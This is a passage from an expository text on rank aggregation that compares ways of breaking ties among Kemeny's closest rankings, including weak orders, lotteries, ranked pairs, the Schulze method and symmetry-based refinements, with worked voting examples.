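If the rule returns all the closest rankings, someone still has to choose one. A hiring committee whose three ballots are abc, bca and cab gets the same three rankings back. Sometimes the set is more helpful. For the five voters, the closest rankings are abc and bca, which both place b above c and differ only in where they place a. If a takes another job, the committee can act without choosing between the two rankings.

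The set of closest rankings can also be very large even when finding one member is trivial. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains that with two voters, the closest rankings are exactly those that respect every pair on which the ballots agree, so either ballot is a closest ranking. Suppose two judges rank twenty skaters and disagree only about who is first and second, who is third and fourth, and so on down the list. Each of the ten disagreements can be resolved either way, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 closest rankings.

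*Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) lets the user limit how many closest rankings the algorithm lists. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) looks for a few rankings that differ as much as possible, and can include some whose total distance from the votes is slightly above the minimum. These lists are useful for exploring the options, but a limit can again force a choice between equally close rankings. In the Condorcet cycle, three rankings are tied for closest, so a list of two has to omit one, and no anonymous and neutral method can decide which.

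With more voters, even checking whether a single ranking is a closest one becomes hard. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that this problem is coNP-complete. A better ranking, once found, can be used to show quickly that the given ranking is not a closest one, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a ranking is. According to the 2026 paper, the problem is already this hard with three voters.

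Some restrictions on the votes guarantee a single closest ranking. If there are four voters and no pair is evenly split, every majority contains at least three of them. A cycle of three majorities would need at least nine agreements between ballots and majorities, but each ballot can agree with at most two of the three, for a total of at most eight. The majorities therefore form a ranking, and it is the only closest one. Another restriction is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives lie on a common line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite on either side. *Parameterized Aspects* notes that the closest ranking is then unique for any odd number of voters.

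### Rankings with ties

The 1,024 rankings of the skaters can be described by a single ranking in which ten pairs of skaters each share a place. A ranking that allows shared places is called a weak order, or a bucket order in computer science. We write (ab)c when a and b share first place above c, and (abc) when all three are tied. Three alternatives have 13 weak orders: six strict rankings, six with one tied pair, and (abc).

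Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, points out that any rule returning a weak order can be rewritten as a set-valued rule that returns every strict ranking obtained by breaking the ties. A set-valued rule can't always be rewritten as one that returns a weak order. Breaking the ties in a weak order on three alternatives gives one, two or six strict rankings, so no weak order can represent the three closest rankings of the Condorcet cycle.

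To compare weak orders with the votes, we extend the Kemeny distance. A pair counts 2 if the two weak orders rank it in opposite directions, 1 if it is tied in only one of them, and 0 otherwise. This doubles the distances between strict rankings. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, prove that the extended distance equals the number of statements "x is at least as high as y" that hold in exactly one of the two orders, since a reversed pair gives two such statements and a pair tied in only one order gives one.

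Under Kemeny's conditions on distance, the tied order (ab) must be exactly halfway between ab and ba. It lies between them, so its distances to them add up to the distance from ab to ba, and swapping the names a and b shows that these two distances are equal.

Suppose one voter submits ab and another ba. The rankings ab and ba each have a total distance of 2 from the votes, and the tie (ab) also has 1 + 1 = 2. The tie is therefore only as close to the votes as either strict ranking, though it looks like the obvious compromise.

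In the Condorcet cycle, each of the three voters orders three pairs that (abc) leaves tied, so (abc) has a total distance of 9 on the new scale. The rankings abc, bca and cab each have a total of 8. Rotating the names changes every weak order except (abc), so an anonymous and neutral rule that returns one weak order must return (abc), even though it isn't one of the closest.

### Why ties never bring the answer closer

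If all votes are strict, then for every weak order some strict ranking is at least as close to the votes. This holds for the Condorcet cycle too.

Let W be a weak order with at least one tie. Break its ties in any way to get a strict ranking R, and let R′ be the strict ranking that orders every tied group the opposite way. For W = (abc)d, for example, R could be abcd, and R′ is then cbad. Compare the three orders with one voter's ballot. If two alternatives are in different groups of W, then W, R and R′ order them the same way, and the pair adds the same amount to all three distances. If they are in the same group, the pair adds 1 to the distance from W. It adds 0 to the distance from one of R and R′ and 2 to the other, which is 1 on average. Adding up the pairs and then the voters gives

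D(W) = (D(R) + D(R′))/2,

where D is the total distance. The smaller of D(R) and D(R′) can't exceed their average, so at least one of the two strict rankings is as close as W or closer.

The formula also implies that if W has the smallest possible total, R and R′ must have the same total, since neither can have a smaller one. A weak order is therefore closest only if every way of breaking its ties also gives a closest ranking. Any two alternatives in a tied group are neighbours in some of those rankings, and swapping them doesn't change the total, so the votes must be evenly split between them. With an odd number of strict votes, no pair is evenly split, so no order with a tie can be closest. With an even number, allowing ties can only add to the set of closest orders. For the voters with abc and cba, it increases the number of closest orders from six to 13, since every weak order has a total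 of 6.

The argument requires strict votes, because ties on the ballots can make a tied result strictly closer. A voter who also ties x and y adds 0 to the distance from W for that pair and 1 to the distance from each of R and R′.

A group can also require ties. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) uses integer programming to find the best weak order, including when the user fixes part of the order's structure in advance. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) also works with constraints on the tied groups. Such constraints remove the conflict only if they happen to fit the symmetry of the votes. In the Condorcet cycle, the six weak orders with exactly one tied pair are equally close to the votes, each with a total distance of 9.

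### Squaring the distances

Kemeny's other proposal, the mean, minimises the sum of the squared distances. Squaring makes one large distance count for more than several moderate ones, which favours compromises. In the Condorcet cycle, abc is at distances 0, 4 and 4 from the votes, so its squares sum to 32. The order (abc) is at distance 3 from each vote, so its squares sum to 27. Every other weak order has a larger sum, so the mean is (abc), the only answer that keeps both symmetries.

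It doesn't always do so. The sums of squares for the three example profiles are as follows. The other six weak orders are left out because none of them has the smallest sum for any of these profiles.

| Weak order | Opposite voters | Condorcet cycle | Five voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (abc) | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| b(ac) | 18 | 35 | 45 |
| (ac)b | 18 | 35 | 69 |
| (ab)c | 26 | 35 | 45 |
| abc | 36 | 32 | 48 |
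| bca | 20 | 32 | 48 |
| bac | 20 | 44 | 52 |

For the voters with abc and cba, three weak orders tie at 18. They are the only three that stay the same when a and c swap names, so symmetry doesn't rule any of them out. The case of the five voters is harder because their tally has no symmetry, and squaring replaces a tie between two strict rankings with a tie between three weak orders.

With four alternatives, squaring the distances can even rule out the symmetric ranking. Suppose four voters submit abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Only the ranking with all four alternatives tied stays the same when the names rotate. It is at distance 6 from each ballot, so its squared distances sum to 4 × 36 = 144. But abcd is at distances 0, 6, 8 and 6, so its sum is smaller, at 36 + 64 + 36 = 136.

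Another argument for squaring the distances has little to do with ties. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) study the mean over strict rankings only, which they call the Squared Kemeny rule. In their example, a website user sorts hotels with weights of 60% for price, 30% for reviews and 10% for location. The Kemeny rule returns the price ranking, because any ranking with more than half the weight is the only closest one. The user presumably wanted reviews and location to have some effect.

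They propose a proportionality condition for cases where only two rankings have any weight. If the two disagree on ten pairs and one has 70% of the weight, the result should agree with that one on seven of the ten. Only the Squared Kemeny rule satisfies this condition together with neutrality, reinforcement and continuity (a large enough group can outweigh any other). They modeled this theorem on Young and Levenglick's, replacing the Condorcet condition with proportionality.

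Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the rankings represent. If two voters submit abc and one submits cba, the Squared Kemeny rule returns bac and acb, but not abc, which two of the three voters wanted. That seems reasonable when the rankings are based on price, with two thirds of the weight, and reviews, with one third, but a majority of a committee may well object. Lederer and colleagues think that Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean too quickly.

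The proportional rule can also return several rankings. For the Condorcet cycle, it returns abc, bca and cab, as the Kemeny rule does. The voters with abc and cba disagree on three pairs, so each voter's proportional share is one and a half. Siding with a voter on one pair or on two is equally proportional, so the rule returns all four rankings other than the two ballots.

### Grouping what the data cannot separate

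Feys, whose impossibility theorem rules out anonymous strict tie-breaking whenever an input is symmetric, proposes dividing the alternatives into groups using the input's symmetries rather than distance. Two alternatives belong to the same group if some renaming of the alternatives turns one into the other and leaves the input unchanged. Feys calls this the orbit partition. When the input is just a tally, with no earlier standings, the Condorcet cycle puts a, b and c in one group. The example with votes abc and cba puts a and c in one group and b in another. In the five-voter example, each alternative is in its own group.

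Feys characterises the orbit partition as the only one that satisfies two axioms. Symmetry-saturation requires a rule to group two alternatives if a symmetry of the input maps one to the other. Maximal fineness requires the rule to separate them if no symmetry does.

The result is true, but the axioms assume nearly all of it. For any two alternatives, exactly one of the axioms applies, and it determines whether they belong in the same class. So the proof needs only the fact that two partitions are equal if each is at least as fine as the other. The important question is whether each axiom is acceptable on its own.

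Feys defends the first by showing that it requires more than equal treatment of names. The only symmetry of the ballots abcd and badc exchanges a with b and c with d at the same time. The orbit partition is {a, b} and {c, d}, but the symmetry also preserves the partition {a, c} and {b, d} as a whole, because it swaps the two groups. A rule could therefore treat all names alike and still separate a from b.

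Because the groups in a weak order are ranked, a renaming that leaves the order unchanged must send each group to itself. Any anonymous and neutral rule that returns weak orders therefore satisfies the first axiom.

The second axiom is harder to accept, because it requires a separation for any difference in the data, however irrelevant. Suppose the ballots are

abcd, abcd, bacd, badc.

Four voters all rank a and b above c and d. Two prefer a to b, and two prefer b to a. The only difference is that a's supporters rank c and d the same way, while b's disagree about them. No symmetry links a and b, so maximal fineness rules out a tie between them, though most committees would surely declare one.

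The orbit partition also leaves its groups unordered, so it can lose a preference that every voter shares. Feys gives the example of eight ballots, two each of abcd, bacd, abdc and badc, for which the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. All eight voters rank a and b above c and d, but the partition doesn't record this. Feys counts eight ways to turn the partition into a strict ranking that keeps each group together, "none more honestly justified than the others". Four of the eight rank c and d above a and b, which contradicts every ballot.

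The same counting underlies Feys's decomposition theorem, which concerns strict rules that keep the members of each group next to one another. Every such rule corresponds to exactly one combination of the orbit partition with a "completion", which orders the members within each group and orders any groups that the existing standings leave level. Feys takes this to show that tie-breaking systems have a forced part, the partition, and an arbitrary part, the completion.

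The theorem is correct but nearly restates its assumption, since a ranking that keeps groups together is an order of groups plus an order inside each. How informative it is depends on the tally. When the tally has no symmetry, every alternative is its own group, and the theorem allows any ranking, even one that reverses a unanimous vote. Feys describes the rules the theorem covers as the reasonable ones, but it leaves out some ordinary rules. When the votes are abc and cba, alphabetical tie-breaking returns abc, which splits the group of a and c by placing b between them.

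### One weak order that keeps both symmetries

People who can accept ties might still want a single ranking of the tied groups. Anonymity allows this, because a symmetry sends each group to itself and so can't change the order of the groups. This contradicts Feys's suggestion that requiring anonymity of the ordered groups would leave no rules in any nontrivial setting. The suggestion would be right if the rules also had to order the alternatives inside each group.

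This lets us adapt the family construction from the ranking theorem. We choose one tally T from each family, order its orbit groups in any way to get a weak order W, and extend the choice to the rest of the family by renaming. Symmetries of T leave W unchanged, so renaming gives each tally only one weak order. The resulting rule is anonymous and neutral, and for any numbers of voters and alternatives it returns exactly one weak order, which ties only alternatives that a symmetry links. If T has no symmetry, W can be a closest strict ranking. For the opposite voters, W can be b(ac) or (ac)b, which are both closest weak orders. For the Condorcet cycle, W must be (abc).

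Familiar scoring rules also return one weak order and treat all names alike. The Borda rule gives an alternative m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0, then ranks by total points. In the Condorcet cycle, each alternative gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so all three tie. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) allow ties in the output because a single weak order can satisfy anonymity and neutrality even when a single strict ranking can't.

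Berker and colleagues choose between aggregation rules by repeatedly splitting the voters at random into two halves and checking how well a rule's results for the halves agree. Without a penalty for ties, a rule that always declared everything tied would agree with itself perfectly. They therefore count half a reversal for every pair that is tied in at least one of the two results, even if it is tied in both, so a weak order with ties is at a positive distance from itself. For comparisons with strict votes, the change affects only the scale.

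Another approach combines all the closest rankings into one. Emelyanova and Muravyov (2021), in *Kemeny rule for preference aggregation*, aim to reduce all exact solutions of the Kemeny rule to a single one for measurement science, where the input rankings may contain ties. For the Condorcet cycle, any such reduction that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must also return the three-way tie (abc).

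Even without a symmetry, combining the closest rankings can produce one that is farther from the votes. One simple method orders the alternatives by their average place in the closest rankings. For the five voters, these are abc and bca, so b has an average place of 1.5, a has 2 and c has 2.5. The result is bac, which the Borda rule also gives, with 6, 5 and 4 points. Its total distance from the votes is 14 on the doubled scale, compared with 12 for either abc or bca.

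## How do a fixed list, a chosen voter and a lottery each pick one ranking?

Averaging the closest rankings can produce a ranking that is farther from the votes, so a group that wants one of the closest has to choose among them. Groups usually do this by using an order they agreed on beforehand, following one member's ballot, or drawing lots.

### A fixed list

The group can order all m! rankings without writing them out by ordering only the alternatives and then sorting the rankings as a dictionary sorts words. Eberl and Lederer complete the Kemeny rule this way. At the first place where two rankings differ, one has an alternative that is earlier in the group's order, and that ranking comes first on the list.

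With the order a, b, c, the list is the dictionary list, and the rule returns abc for both the Condorcet cycle and the five voters. With the order c, a, b, the list is cab, cba, acb, abc, bca, bac, and the rule returns cab for the cycle. It still returns abc for the five voters, because neither of their two closest rankings starts with c, and a comes before b in this order.

Like the alphabetical tie-breaking described earlier, the rule is anonymous but not neutral. Eberl and Lederer defend the fixed list with a profile in which each possible ranking has exactly one supporter, so "there is no fair way to distinguish between the output rankings". They are right about that profile, but the list also settles ties in which the tally has no symmetry, such as that of the five voters. The bias is also permanent, so a department that uses alphabetical order every year favours the same names in every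 tie.

Bubboloni and Gori, who call such an order a tie-breaking agenda, warn that a careless tie-breaking rule can make a voting rule lose the properties for which a group chose it. A fixed list preserves at least reinforcement. For a single-valued rule, reinforcement means that if two separate groups adopt the same ranking, the combined group adopts it too.

Let K(P) be the set of closest rankings for a group P. The Kemeny rule's own reinforcement, in the notation of *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015), is

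K(P + Q) = K(P) ∩ K(Q) whenever K(P) and K(Q) overlap.

Suppose P and Q use the same list and both adopt R. Then R is in both K(P) and K(Q), so it is also a closest ranking for the combined group. The combined group's other closest rankings are all in K(P), and R comes before the rest of K(P) on the list. The combined group therefore adopts R.

This proof works for any fixed list of rankings and any set-valued rule with reinforcement, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary order or the Kemeny distance.

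### A chosen voter

A group can also take the order from the ballot of one voter, the chair, which keeps neutrality and gives up anonymity.

The chair's own ranking comes first on the chair's list, so the rule returns it whenever it is among the closest. In the Condorcet cycle, the chair always gets the ranking on their ballot. In the five-voter profile, a chair who voted abc or bca also gets their own ranking. A chair who voted cab gets abc, because they prefer a to b.

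This last case shows that "follow the chair's ballot" needs a precise definition. The dictionary order compares the first-place candidates, a and b, and picks abc because the chair prefers a to b. But the chair's favourite is c, which is last in abc and second in bca, so a rule that placed the chair's favourite as high as possible would return bca.

Choosing whichever tied ranking is nearest to the chair's doesn't break the tie either, since abc and bca are both at Kemeny distance 2 from the chair's ranking, cab. Giving the chair's ballot slightly more weight has the same effect. If it counts as 1.01 votes, the total distance for each tied ranking rises from 6 to 6.02, so they remain tied.

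Whether reinforcement holds depends on who chairs the combined group. Suppose two groups with different chairs both adopt R. If either chair leads the combined group, it also adopts R, by the same argument as for a fixed list. That chair's ballot puts R first among the closest rankings for the chair's original group, and the combined group chooses from a subset of those rankings.

When two groups merge and elect a new chair, they can reverse a ranking that both had adopted. Suppose each group has one voter with abc, who is the chair, and one with cba. All six rankings are equally close to the votes in each group, so both groups adopt their chair's ranking, abc. The four voters together still split evenly on every pair, so if they elect a voter with cba as chair, they adopt cba. Giving the chair to the most senior member prevents this, because the most senior member of the combined group already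 chaired one of the two groups.

The tie-breaker can also be someone who doesn't otherwise vote. *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2015) mentions the Vice President, who breaks ties in the United States Senate. If the tie-breaker settles their ranking before the election, it works like a fixed list. If they form it after seeing the candidates, it is closer to an extra ballot that counts only in ties.

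### Drawing lots

A lottery assigns a probability to each closest ranking. It is anonymous if these probabilities depend only on the tally, and neutral if renaming the alternatives renames the rankings without changing their probabilities. A lottery satisfies both conditions if it gives every closest ranking the same chance. It also satisfies them if it uses a randomly drawn voter's ballot or a random order of the alternatives as the list.

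Freeman and colleagues note that when choosing only a winner, breaking ties by a random order of the alternatives gives every tied alternative the same chance. The same method can give tied rankings different chances. The table compares the methods for the two main examples and for two voters who vote abc and bca. The rankings closest to those two votes are abc, bac and bca.

| Votes | Equal chances | Random order | Random voter |
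| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet cycle | abc 1/3, bca 1/3, cab 1/3 | abc 1/3, bca 1/3, cab 1/3 | abc 1/3, bca 1/3, cab 1/3 |
| Five voters | abc 1/2, bca 1/2 | abc 1/2, bca 1/2 | abc 3/5, bca 2/5 |
| abc and bca | abc 1/3, bac 1/3, bca 1/3 | abc 1/2, bac 1/6, bca 1/3 | abc 1/2, bca 1/2 |

For the five voters, choosing a voter at random favors abc because the voter who submitted cab sides with the two who submitted abc. If that ballot were instead read as placing c as high as possible, the probabilities would be reversed. In the last row, abc is the only closest ranking that starts with a, so a random order selects it whenever a comes before b, which happens half the time.

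The choice of lottery matters more when the set of closest rankings is large. In the earlier example, two judges rank twenty skaters and disagree about ten neighbouring pairs. Giving all 1,024 closest rankings the same chance amounts to tossing a separate coin for each disagreement, so each judge prevails on five pairs on average. The chance that the result matches one of the two ballots is 2 in 1,024. Drawing a judge at random always produces one of the ballots, so one judge prevails on all ten pairs.

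That seems to favour equal chances. The main argument against them is in Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987). Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with one of them. Tideman's interest in the subject goes back to age 12, when he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend Charlotte as well. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

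When rankings tie, giving each an equal chance can reward the same trick. Suppose two voters submit ab and ba, so each candidate has a 1/2 chance of coming first. If b's supporters then nominate c, whom both voters rank directly below b, the ballots become abc and bca, as in the last row of the table. The chance that b comes first rises to 2/3. If a randomly chosen voter decides instead, it stays at 1/2.

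A random order leaves b's chance unchanged here, but not if the voters disagree about the clones. With ballots abc and cba, all six rankings are equally close. A random order then ranks a first only a third of the time, while a random voter still does so half the time. Clones can change the Kemeny result even without ties, so a random voter only keeps the tie-breaking from adding to their effect. *Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) shows that the choice between a random candidate and a random vote can also affect how hard it is to compute a manipulating ballot.

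### Is a lottery fair?

Freeman and colleagues regard anonymity and neutrality as a basic fairness requirement for tie-breaking, and reject fixed lists and chosen voters for that reason. The Condorcet cycle is a good argument for this view. Any method that is certain to return abc in that case puts applicant a first for a reason unrelated to the votes. A lottery must also put someone first, but it can give all three applicants the same chance.

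The lottery treats the candidates equally only until the draw, however. If it produces abc, then a is offered the job, and the committee can't use the ballots to explain to b or c why they lost. The committee can't confirm the result by repeating the procedure either, since a second draw from the same ballots may produce bca. Wichmann, who has written software for counting the single transferable vote, saw that two programs for the same method reported random choices they could have avoided, and thought such reports might give the impression that chance had picked the winners.

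The committee can solve part of this problem by closing the vote, drawing an order of the alternatives in public, and only then counting the ballots. Anyone with the ballots and the published order can check the result. This procedure is the random-order lottery, so it has the same probabilities and the same weakness to clones.

A shared order also helps when groups merge. Suppose two departments each have a Condorcet cycle and both draw abc. If the combined group draws again, its chance of adopting abc is only 1/3. If both departments and the combined group use the same randomly drawn order, the reinforcement proof for fixed lists applies to the actual results, so the combined group also adopts abc.

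The argument for equal chances is weaker for the five voters because their tally has no symmetry. A group that draws lots in such a case is choosing not to look in the votes for a reason to prefer one of the tied rankings.

### Ranked pairs

Because symmetry can force a tie, Tideman splits a voting rule into two parts. The first returns a set of winners, and the second picks one of them, either at random or by a non-anonymous method.

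Ranked pairs, the rule Tideman proposed for the first part, goes through the pairs of candidates from the largest majority to the smallest. It accepts each majority's preference unless that would contradict those already accepted. For the five voters, it first puts b above c, by 4–1. The majorities for a over b and c over a are both 3–2. If the rule takes a over b first, the result is abc, and if it takes c over a first, the result is bca. Tideman's version allows every order of the tied pairs, so it returns both rankings. For the Condorcet cycle, it returns abc, bca and cab. The Kemeny rule returns the same rankings in both cases.

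To get a single winner, Tideman draws a random voter after the count, and that voter picks their favourite among the tied winners. Tideman also conjectured that the set of winners was immune to clones even when majorities are tied. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, refuted this with an election of nine voters and seven candidates, in which one candidate can win only if a clone of another is on the ballot. They instead use one voter's ballot during the count to order the tied pairs. Pairs containing the voter's favourite come first, in the order in which the voter ranks the other member, then the remaining pairs containing the second choice, and so on. The ballot is also used to decide any pair that is evenly split.

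Breaking ties with a voter's ballot keeps clones together in the final ranking. Two clones have the same margin against any outsider, and the ballot takes the outsiders in the same order for both. Zavist and Tideman show that an outsider could end up between the clones only if it tied with both and the tie-breaking ballot ranked it between them. By the definition of clones, no voter ranks an outsider between them.

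The method can rank the chosen voter's last choice first, because the ballot determines only which majorities take priority. In the Condorcet cycle, suppose this voter submitted abc. The pair a and b comes first, and the majority puts a above b. The pair a and c comes next, and the majority puts c above a. The result is cab, so the voter's last choice wins. The same happens if the draw selects either of the other two voters.

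| Votes | Tie-breaking ballot | Used after the count | Used during the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet cycle | abc | abc | cab |
| Condorcet cycle | bca | bca | abc |
| Condorcet cycle | cab | cab | bca |
| Five voters | abc | abc | abc |
| Five voters | bca | bca | abc |
| Five voters | cab | abc | bca |

For the five voters, drawing a random ballot therefore gives abc a probability of 3/5 if the group draws after the count and 4/5 if it draws during the count. Both lotteries are anonymous and neutral.

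The timing of the tie-breaking also affects how hard the result is to compute. Brill and Fischer (2012), in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, point out that researchers had often confused Tideman's neutral, set-valued version with a version that uses a fixed tie-breaking order. With a fixed order, a computer can find the result quickly. In the neutral version, finding one possible ranking or checking whether a given ranking is possible is still easy, but deciding whether a given candidate comes first in at least one possible ranking is NP-complete.

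Their proof turns a logical formula into an election with four candidates for each variable, one for each clause, and one extra candidate, d. The ways of breaking the ties correspond to ways of setting the variables to true or false, and d can win exactly when some setting makes the whole formula true. A fast algorithm for finding all possible winners would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can be made true, and no fast general method for that is known.

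Using a chair's ballot during the count avoids this difficulty because the ballot selects one order of the pairs. Using it after the count requires finding all the possible winners first, so the problem is as hard as before. Brill and Fischer add that drawing the chair at random before the count makes the procedure anonymous and neutral as a lottery while keeping it fast. They also expect few tied pairs when voters far outnumber candidates, so the neutral version may be manageable in practice.

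### The Schulze method

The Schulze method is another rule based on majorities. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Debian software project and several Pirate Parties among its users, and a revision from October 2026 counts more than 200 organisations. The method compares two candidates by chains of majorities. For example, majorities for a over b and b over c form a chain from a to c. A chain's strength is that of its weakest majority. Candidate x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than any chain from y to x.

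For the five voters, b beats c by a margin of 3, while the chain from c through a to b has a strength of only 1, so the method ranks b above c. The strongest chains between a and each of the others have a strength of 1 in both directions, so the method does not determine where a goes and allows abc, bac and bca.

Schulze resolves ties by putting the voters in random order and consulting their ballots in turn. An organisation's bylaws can put the chairperson's ballot first, which turns the lottery into a chosen-voter rule. If every ballot ranks two candidates equally, a random order of the candidates decides between them.

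*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) objects that a random ballot fits poorly with the rest of the method, because the resulting order may be one that no slight change in the vote count would produce. This can happen if the five-voter example gains one voter with bac and one with cab. Their ballots are opposites, so the margins stay the same. If the draw selects bac, and that ballot fills in the comparisons the method left open, the result is bac, which goes against the majorities for a over b and for c over a. A slight change in the margins would have led to abc or bca, each of which goes against only one of these majorities.

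The paper suggests putting the majorities in random order and adding i/m² to the strength of the i-th, which is too little to change which of two majorities is stronger unless they were tied. In the example, this makes one of the two narrow majorities slightly stronger than the other, so abc and bca each have a probability of 1/2 and bac can't occur.

### Adding small random weights

Freeman and colleagues look for a tie-breaking method that works with many voting rules. Ties can arise in the middle of a count, and treating the tied candidates alike can have odd results. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, suppose three voters submit cba, two submit abc and two submit bac. Candidates a and b tie for elimination. If the rule eliminates both, c wins, although four of the seven voters rank c last. If there were a thousand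 copies of each ballot, a single voter switching first choice between a and b would break the tie, and c would lose to the survivor by a wide margin.

Freeman and colleagues therefore count a candidate as tied if it could win under some way of breaking the intermediate ties. Here those candidates are a and b. To choose between them, Freeman and colleagues change the weights of the votes by small random amounts and rerun the rule. They prove that, under mild conditions, each candidate's probability of winning doesn't depend on the size of the changes, as long as the changes are small enough.

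In the version they prefer, each ballot's weight gets an independent random adjustment from a normal distribution. They study winners, but the same method can choose among closest rankings. In the Condorcet cycle, the ranking on the heaviest ballot wins, so each of the three has a probability of 1/3. For the five voters, extra weight on cab makes no difference, because cab is equally far from abc and bca. The winner is whichever of abc and bca gets more extra weight in total from its two voters, so each has a probability of 1/2. For the two voters with abc and bca, the ranking on the heavier ballot wins, and the compromise bac has a probability of 0.

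This is the only anonymous and neutral scheme of its kind that satisfies four conditions. It changes the weights only of rankings that someone submitted, and those changes have finite variance. Splitting the electorate in two, adjusting each part separately and adding the results has the same effect as adjusting the whole electorate at once. Copying every ballot the same number of times leaves the lottery unchanged.

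The last condition requires a normal distribution. With many copies of a ballot, the total adjustment is a sum of many independent amounts, which is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Only adjustments that are normal from the start give the same lottery for every number of copies. With other distributions, the number of copies can make very little difference in practice. Freeman and colleagues consider the ballots abc, cba, bac and cab, for which all three candidates tie under the Borda rule. With adjustments drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, c wins with probability 0.3958 when there is one copy of each ballot and 0.3956 when there are two.

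Candidate c does better than the others in both cases because two voters rank c first and the other two rank c last, so shifting weight between the ballots changes c's score the most. This makes c the most likely to finish first and also the most likely to finish last. A group may not want its tie-breaking to favour the candidate who divides it most.

Freeman and colleagues also report that the normal version is immune to clones, as is choosing a random voter. A version that adjusts all m! possible rankings, including those nobody submitted, is not immune. For the Borda rule and similar scoring rules, it gives every tied candidate the same chance, so extra nominations help just as they do in an ordinary draw.

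## How far can the votes themselves break the tie?

An anonymous and neutral rule can't choose one ranking when the tally is symmetric, but most ties don't come from symmetric tallies. Suppose two people rank ten applicants, and each picks one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings at random. Their ballots will almost certainly differ, in which case both are closest rankings. Exactly one renaming of the applicants turns the first ballot into the second. The tally is symmetric only if the same renaming also turns the second ballot into the first, which happens when it only swaps separate pairs of names. There are 9,495 such renamings, so symmetry forces the tie in about one case out of 382. In the other cases, a rule can use a difference between the ballots to break the tie.

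### The most popular singleton ranking

In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia proposed a simple way to break the tie using the votes. The method counts the supporters of every possible ranking, including those that nobody submitted. A ranking is a singleton if no other ranking has the same number of supporters. The singleton with the most supporters breaks the tie, just as a fixed order of the alternatives or a chair's ballot would.

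For the five voters, abc and bca have two supporters each, cab has one, and the other three rankings have none. Only cab has a number of supporters that no other ranking shares, so the method returns abc, the same ranking a chair who voted cab would choose.

The method is anonymous because it uses only the tally. It is neutral because each ranking keeps the same number of supporters when the alternatives are renamed, so the singleton and the final result are renamed in the same way.

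The name "most popular" can mislead, because the deciding ranking here is the least popular of the three submitted. One voter's ballot settles a tie between two pairs of voters. This doesn't violate anonymity, since the result would be the same if a different voter had submitted cab. But it's hard to see why having a unique number of supporters should give a ranking this influence.

The method also fails at some tallies that aren't symmetric. With one ballot for abc and one for bca, two rankings have one supporter each and four have none, so there is no singleton. This tally isn't symmetric, because the only renaming that turns abc into bca also turns bca into cab, which nobody submitted. The same problem is almost certain when a few people rank many alternatives. For example, five committee members who rank ten applicants will usually submit five different rankings, each with one supporter.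 The method therefore suits large electorates with few alternatives.

When there is no singleton, the group needs a backup tie-breaking rule. Xia shows that the complete method is anonymous at every profile if the backup is anonymous, and neutral at every profile if the backup is neutral. Using a fixed list as the backup makes the method anonymous, while using a chosen voter makes it neutral.

### Keeping both properties wherever possible

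To say how well a tie-breaking method can do, we need to apply anonymity and neutrality to one profile at a time. For each profile, we check only whether renaming the voters leaves the result unchanged and whether renaming the alternatives renames them in the same way in the result.

A refinement of a set-valued rule always chooses from the outcomes that the rule returns. In *Fair and Fast Tie-Breaking for Voting*, Xia (2022) defined the fairest tie-breaking as one that preserves anonymity and neutrality at every profile where some single-valued refinement can. Later work calls the resulting rule a most equitable refinement.

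Under the Kemeny rule, the votes themselves can break a tie exactly when their tally isn't symmetric. To prove that a most equitable refinement always exists, Xia applies the family construction from the ranking theorem to these tallies. Any backup will do for symmetric tallies, because no single-valued refinement can be both anonymous and neutral there. If gcd(n, m!) = 1, no tally is symmetric, so the backup is never needed.

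A symmetric tally may still determine a winner or a committee when it can't determine a full ranking. If abc and cba receive equal numbers of votes, swapping a and c leaves the tally unchanged and b in place. The group can therefore elect b, or choose a and c as an unordered committee of two, without favouring a name, but it can't rank all three without favouring a or c.

The same paper shows that an anonymous, neutral rule can choose a single committee of k members for every profile if and only if every way of writing m as a sum of divisors of n (counting 1 as a divisor) contains some terms that add up to k. With six voters and five candidates, such a rule exists for choosing two candidates but not for choosing one. The sum 2 + 3 contains a 2 but no 1, and every other way of writing 5 as a sum of divisors of 6 contains terms that add up to 2.

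For an ordered list of the top k alternatives, the condition is that none of the numbers from m − k + 1 to m is a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1. It holds for three voters and the top two of five alternatives, because neither 4 nor 5 is a multiple of 3. But the result can be as poor as it was for single winners. If the ballots are abcde, bcade and cabde, the list must contain d and e, which all three voters ranked below a, b and c.

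### Most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking

The existence proof doesn't give a practical method, because it involves choosing a tally from every family in advance. Bubboloni and Gori, who used a similar construction, thought it manageable only for small numbers of voters and alternatives. Xia's method, most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking, avoids this problem by working out the chosen tally only for the family that comes up. Its inputs are a tally and a set of tied outcomes. For complete strict ballots and tied rankings, it has four steps.

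1. Look for symmetries. A renaming that preserves the tally must turn the first ballot into some ballot with equal support. Exactly one renaming turns one strict ranking into another, so there are at most n renamings to check. If any of them moves an alternative and preserves the tally, use the backup.
2. Take each ranking that has the largest number of supporters. Rename the alternatives throughout the tally so that this ranking becomes abc….
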